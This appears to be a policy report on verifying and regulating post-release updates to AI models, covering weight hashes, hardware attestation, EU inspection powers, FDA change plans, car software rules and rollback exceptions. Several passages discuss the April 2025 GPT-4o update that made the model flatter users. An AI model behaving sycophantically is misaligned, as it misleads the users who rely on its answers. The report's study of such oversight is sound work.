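A developer could file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, as Wang proposed for internal use. If the developer later hands over a file with the same hash, the auditor knows that these are the weights it hashed and that they existed by the filing date. The developer has to keep the file, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash.

A hash doesn't show how large a change was, or that the company is serving the filed weights. A company could file one checkpoint on 1 March and put another into service on 1 April, and the filing would still look correct. An honest company's served copy can also fail to match the filed hash, because a quantised copy has a different hash. A rule would have to require the hash of the copy that users are served.

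An inspector with access to the servers could compute that hash, but it would cover only the machines inspected, at the time of the inspection. Hardware attestation could make the check continuous. The model runs in a sealed part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which produces a signed record of the software and weights loaded there. Users or auditors can compare this record with the filed hash. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, the wait for the first token rose by 9–16%, while total output fell by less than 3% when the chip handled 64 requests at once. Leading models run on many chips, so the slowdown could differ for them.

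Attestation would also make small A/B tests much easier to find, because anyone in the test could see that the record didn't match the published one. But the developer has to cooperate by running the system on every server, publishing the hashes and using serving software that others can examine. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs could work without special hardware, but they take several minutes to generate for a 13-billion-parameter model, according to Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study.

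### Which triggers can outsiders check?

| Trigger | What an outsider can establish | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch | The date, by opening an account | Little more |
| Changed checkpoint | That the answers changed, but often not why | The hash of the weights in service, or attestation |
| A/B test on 1% of users | Very little without hundreds of accounts | Records of which users got which version |
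| Compute threshold | A rough estimate at best | Training logs and records of chip use |
| Capability change | A difference in test scores, if someone tested the old version | Both checkpoints and the strongest setup for each |
| Internal use | Almost nothing, unless an employee reports it | Access logs and a way to check for undisclosed computers |

A compute trigger is the hardest to verify from a model's answers, because two models can behave alike after very different amounts of training. Under the EU's one-third rule, even the company modifying a model may not know how much compute was used to train the original. A capability trigger is easier to check if the developer keeps the old snapshot available, but if the developer replaces the model behind an alias, outsiders may be unable to run new tests on the old version.

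### Who can inspect

The European Commission has the clearest inspection powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access general-purpose models and require corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and any level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would track the inspection, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test prompts and treat them differently. With this access, inspectors could compare the hash of the weights in service with a filed hash. They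 could also request the deployment records that show when an A/B test began. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

These powers are better suited to investigating a suspected breach than to finding one. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. An A/B test could easily end before an evaluation began, though the records should remain. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial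 evidence of a breach.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI also let the authorities inspect services and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms. The American state laws rely mainly on documents that developers write themselves. California's SB 53 sets up no routine inspections that would reveal an unannounced checkpoint. Outside monitoring and employees' reports therefore matter more in California than in the EU. However, a statistical alarm alone could not establish that a model was "substantially modified".

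## Rules for updates after release

An inspector who finds an unannounced update can act only if the update broke a rule. When a rule depends on a release date, an update either counts as a new release or isn't covered. Regulators of medical software and cars instead assume products will keep changing and regulate how makers may change them.

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. FDA regulations require a new review for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. For smaller changes, the manufacturer only has to document the change in its own records. These rules work badly for software that improves through retraining, because every worthwhile retraining could need its own review.

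With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a range of future changes together with the device. The first plans date from 2020, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: a list of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a description of how it will develop and test each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA (2025) kept these parts when it replaced the document in August 2025.

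Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans. Its plan covers retraining on new scans, and each new version must find at least 92% of the strokes in a separate test set. If a retrained version finds 93%, the company can ship it without asking the FDA. If it finds 91%, shipping it would deviate from the plan and would probably require a new submission. A version that also diagnosed tumours would fall outside the plan however well it scored, because the device would have a new intended use. Deviating from a plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond by seizing it or seeking an injunction.

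The FDA also limits how far approved changes can add up. Manufacturers often get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. They can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

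### Can a developer list a chatbot's changes beforehand?

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. That is feasible for stroke software, which has one task and a measurable error rate. But a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use to limit its changes, and post-training a chatbot can affect its answers on any subject. In a 2024 draft on plans for all kinds of devices, the FDA accepted changes that "significantly modify an existing risk" but generally not those that "introduce a new risk", according to FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change*. A developer often can't tell in advance whether a round of post-training will modify an existing risk or introduce a new one.

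The FDA is unsure how well change plans suit this technology. In November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, although it had approved plans for other devices (Healthcare Dive). A year later, in *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on AI for mental health, Guerrieri (2025) asked how specific the planned changes could be "given the nature of the technology" and what limits automatic updates would need.

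The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic shows both the promise of a plan and its main weakness. Guerrieri's slides call for assessing the collective impact of changes, and this update's problem came from the combined effect of its changes. But OpenAI did test the combined model, though not for sycophancy, so the update would have passed under any plan that relied on the same tests.

A plan for a general-purpose model would work better if it listed limits instead of changes. The developer could make any update that kept the model below agreed scores for deception, sycophancy, help with cyberattacks and so on, and would need approval to exceed any of them. The developer would not have to predict what an update will do. The limits would not cover behaviour that nobody thought to measure, so the developer would also have to monitor the model in use and add limits as new faults appeared.

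In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, the FDA similarly asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That monitoring could include repeating the original tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the device's work. The discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything.

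Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports the exchange, on the grounds that a study before launch covers only one version of the model. Innolitics is a consultancy that builds such devices and prepares their FDA submissions, and the exchange would save its clients money. Lenz is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), writing that the FDA has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that current quality rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative system's performance may drift without a discrete change. A plan that tests only new versions would miss that drift.

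### Matching a car's software to its approval

Before a new type of car goes on sale in Europe, an authority approves it under separate UN regulations for steering, braking and other systems. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs later software updates. In the EU, it has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers update approved features after registration, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency.

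The approval authority first audits the vehicle manufacturer's process for managing updates. A manufacturer that passes gets a certificate for up to three years, and the authority can check at any time that it still complies. The manufacturer then assesses each update itself. Under UN (2021), it has to consider whether the update changes anything in the approval documents, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. If the vehicle no longer matches its approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval.

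An identifier called an RXSWIN links the software to the approval. The X stands for the regulation number, so steering software has an R79SWIN because Regulation 79 covers steering. The identifier must change when a software update leads to an extended or new approval. After a smaller update it can stay the same, but the manufacturer must record the new version and a hash or similar check value in a register that authorities can audit. An inspector can read the identifier, or the software versions, through the car's diagnostic port.

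Most of this record-keeping would work for hosted AI models. A developer could return an identifier with every answer and keep a register of the weights, prompts and filters behind it. Customers who use an alias would then see when the assessed version changed, and people in an A/B test could see that their identifier differed from the published one. Users would have to trust the company's servers to report the correct identifier, unless an inspector or hardware attestation confirmed it.

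The decision about which updates need fresh approval would be harder to copy. The steering regulation defines requirements and tests, so an engineer can check whether an update affects them. No comparable list exists for everything a chatbot might do. Developers could have one identifier for each risk they assess, such as biology or cyberattacks, and change it whenever the old results for that risk no longer held. They would still judge this themselves, as carmakers do.

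OpenAI would probably have registered the April 2025 update as a small change that left its earlier assessments valid. The register would not have prevented the mistake, but an inspector could have used it to see which tests OpenAI relied on and whether anyone had considered flattery.

### When the update is the repair

If a law had required OpenAI to wait 30 days before every change to GPT-4o's weights, the rollback that began on 28 April 2025 could not have begun until 28 May. The flattering version would have stayed in service for more than a month instead of less than a week. If the law had also covered system prompts, OpenAI's first fix would have had to wait until 27 May. The law would also have delayed the faulty update, but an extra month helps only if the developer uses it to look for the right problem.

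The FDA's plans don't solve this, because the 2022 law allows a plan only if the device would remain safe and effective without the planned changes, according to FDA Law Blog. Plans can therefore cover improvements, but urgent repairs need another route.

One remedy is to let developers return to an earlier assessed version at any time. Reverting is quick, and the developer already knows how that version behaves with real users. Regulation 156 has a narrower requirement that a car be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted wireless update. A rule for AI could similarly require developers to keep the last assessed version ready to run.

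A developer could abuse an exemption for returning to earlier versions by switching to an old one because it costs less to run, or by alternating between two versions to experiment on users. An old model may also be more dangerous than when the developer assessed it, if it now has new tools or if attackers have since learned to get around its safeguards. The exemption should therefore cover only recent versions with the tools they had at the time, and the developer should have to announce the switch the same day. Returning to the previous version can also restore an older fault. GPT-4o's March version was itself too flattering, and if every earlier version has the same flaw, the developer has no safe version to return to.

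Such cases need a newly trained fix, which an emergency exception would allow. The developer would release the fix at once and a regulator would review it afterwards, much as in Wang's proposal for internal use. A developer could abuse the exception by bundling other improvements with the fix and calling the whole package urgent. Later review would do little to deter this, because a regulator will hesitate to withdraw a model that fixes the fault and that millions of people are using. The exception could expire automatically, say after 30 days, unless the fix had passed a normal assessment. This would help because the developer, rather than the regulator, would bear the consequences of delay.

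A third remedy is to require the wait only for updates that make a model more capable. Most repairs could then go out immediately, and no official would have to decide what counts as an emergency. But the flattering update would probably have gone out immediately too, and developers would have a reason to understate a new version's scores.

| Rule | The flattering update | Return to the March version | Newly trained fix |
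|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day wait for every change | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| The same, with free returns | Waits | Immediate, if that version had passed an assessment | Waits |
| The same, with an emergency exception | Waits | Immediate, with later review | Immediate, with later review |
| Wait only for capability gains | Probably immediate | Immediate | Immediate, unless it also adds capability |

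The best rule would probably let developers return to an earlier version without permission, and include an emergency exception that expires. Returning to an earlier version would handle most failed updates, so emergencies would be rare enough for a regulator to examine each one. A waiting period only for updates that increase capability makes sense if the law is only about dangerous abilities, but it doesn't protect against changes in behaviour.

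### Minimum intervals between releases

A minimum interval looks much simpler to enforce. If the law requires 30 days between releases, anyone can check compliance by comparing the dates of two launch announcements. It would also slow the present pace of releases. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counted four Google models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. With a 30-day interval, Google could have released only two in that time.

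However, how often a company releases models depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI would satisfy even a four-month minimum interval if only the EU placement dates of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra counted. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex and updated its Instant models twice between the first two dates, and counting those as releases would make the gaps much shorter. If every change of weights counted, the GPT-4o rollback would have broken a 30-day minimum, because it began four days after the update it reversed.

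The main objection is that developers would save up improvements and release them in larger steps. Suppose a model's score on some test rises by 2% a week. Each new version would score about 8% higher than the last if releases came every four weeks, and about 29% higher if they came every 13 weeks (1.02¹³ ≈ 1.29). Users and defenders would have longer to prepare for each release, but the change would be bigger and they would have less experience with models close to the new one.

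Larger packages are also harder to debug because their changes can interact, as they did in GPT-4o. Four changes can interact in six pairs and twelve can interact in 66, not counting larger combinations, so engineers have more possible causes to separate when a fault appears. Rolling back a larger package also means giving up more useful improvements, which is why OpenAI did not go back beyond GPT-4o's March version.

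Bundling updates into fewer releases could allow a proper assessment of each one. A developer can put a new version through four weeks of outside testing every quarter, but not every week. However, a minimum interval between releases doesn't require the developer to spend the extra time on testing, so a rule meant to ensure proper assessment should require the tests directly.

Developers could also avoid the minimum interval without bundling. If only new weights count as a release, they can improve the tools and memory around an unchanged model, and if only general availability counts, they can extend previews. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches to get direct feedback from interested users. That is a sensible precaution, but a company could keep such a phase open to anyone who opted in and so supply its next model before the interval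 ended.

An interval is also hard to apply to a company with several kinds of model. If it covers the whole company, releasing a small, cheap model delays the next large one, even though the small one may be safer. If it applies separately to each model family, the company can create more families to release more often. These predictions are based on incentives rather than experience. Every repair to the rule, such as exempting small models or counting only significant gains in capability, brings back judgements that outsiders can't easily check, which removes the main advantage of an interval.

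### Change logs, notices and prior approval

A public change log is the least burdensome remedy for the developer. In 2025, OpenAI voluntarily promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. Regulation 156 requires more. Before a wireless update runs, the carmaker must be able to tell the user the update's purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions, and afterwards whether it succeeded. One notice may cover a group of similar updates, which would also suit a chatbot whose developer edits the prompt twice a week.

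The developer writes the log, so it can omit a change in the model's behaviour or an entire update. OpenAI's note on the April update didn't mention the flattery because the company had not recognised it. If each update had an identifier that appeared both in the log and with the model's answers, outsiders could catch some omissions by looking for identifiers missing from the log.

When notifying a regulator, a company can include information it wouldn't publish, such as test results, hashes and the number of people in an A/B test. The EU's Code of Practice already requires some of this through its updated reports. But notices of every change could overwhelm the regulator. If ten developers each updated five models every week, it would get 2,600 notices a year. The car rules largely avoid this by having the manufacturer keep the register and provide it when the authority asks. Carmakers that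 don't store the identifier on the vehicle must also declare every change of software version. A paper on the newer version of the regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, proposes deleting that duty.

Companies that build products on another developer's model also need notice of updates. A hospital product may depend on a general-purpose model that the product's maker doesn't control, and the FDA has described such models as "intended to change rapidly over time". The August 2026 discussion paper asks how device makers could detect and respond to these updates. Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples. The paper also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, which, according to Innolitics, could include "update notification commitments". Innolitics notes that the FDA acknowledges developers' "limited incentive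 to disclose". It advises device makers to negotiate for fixed versions and notice of changes, and has proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch unexpected changes to the model. A large customer may be able to get such terms, but a small one will usually have to accept what the developer offers.

Prior approval gives a regulator the most information and the power to ask for more before anyone is exposed to an update. It also delays good updates along with bad ones. Arnold & Porter explain that, for generative AI in medical devices, the FDA is considering options ranging from internal records to authorisation before each change. The FDA has not said which changes would need which treatment.

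| Method | Work for the developer | What the public learns | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public change log | A few sentences per update | That something changed, and whatever the developer mentions | The same as the public |
| Notice to a regulator | A form, a hash and test results | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes it | When each update happened and how it scored |
| Prior approval | Full evidence, then a delay | That an authority accepted the change | The full evidence, and answers to its questions |

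None of these would reliably have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's log would have been incomplete, and its notice would have contained good scores. An examiner might have asked about sycophancy, but might equally have accepted the results. That chance hardly justifies the burden of requiring approval for every update. Approval is easier to justify for a few rare changes, such as removing a major safeguard or exceeding an agreed limit on dangerous capability. For routine updates, a public log backed by a register that inspectors can open without warning would be far less burdensome. If an update went wrong, inspectors could use these records to reconstruct what the developer knew.
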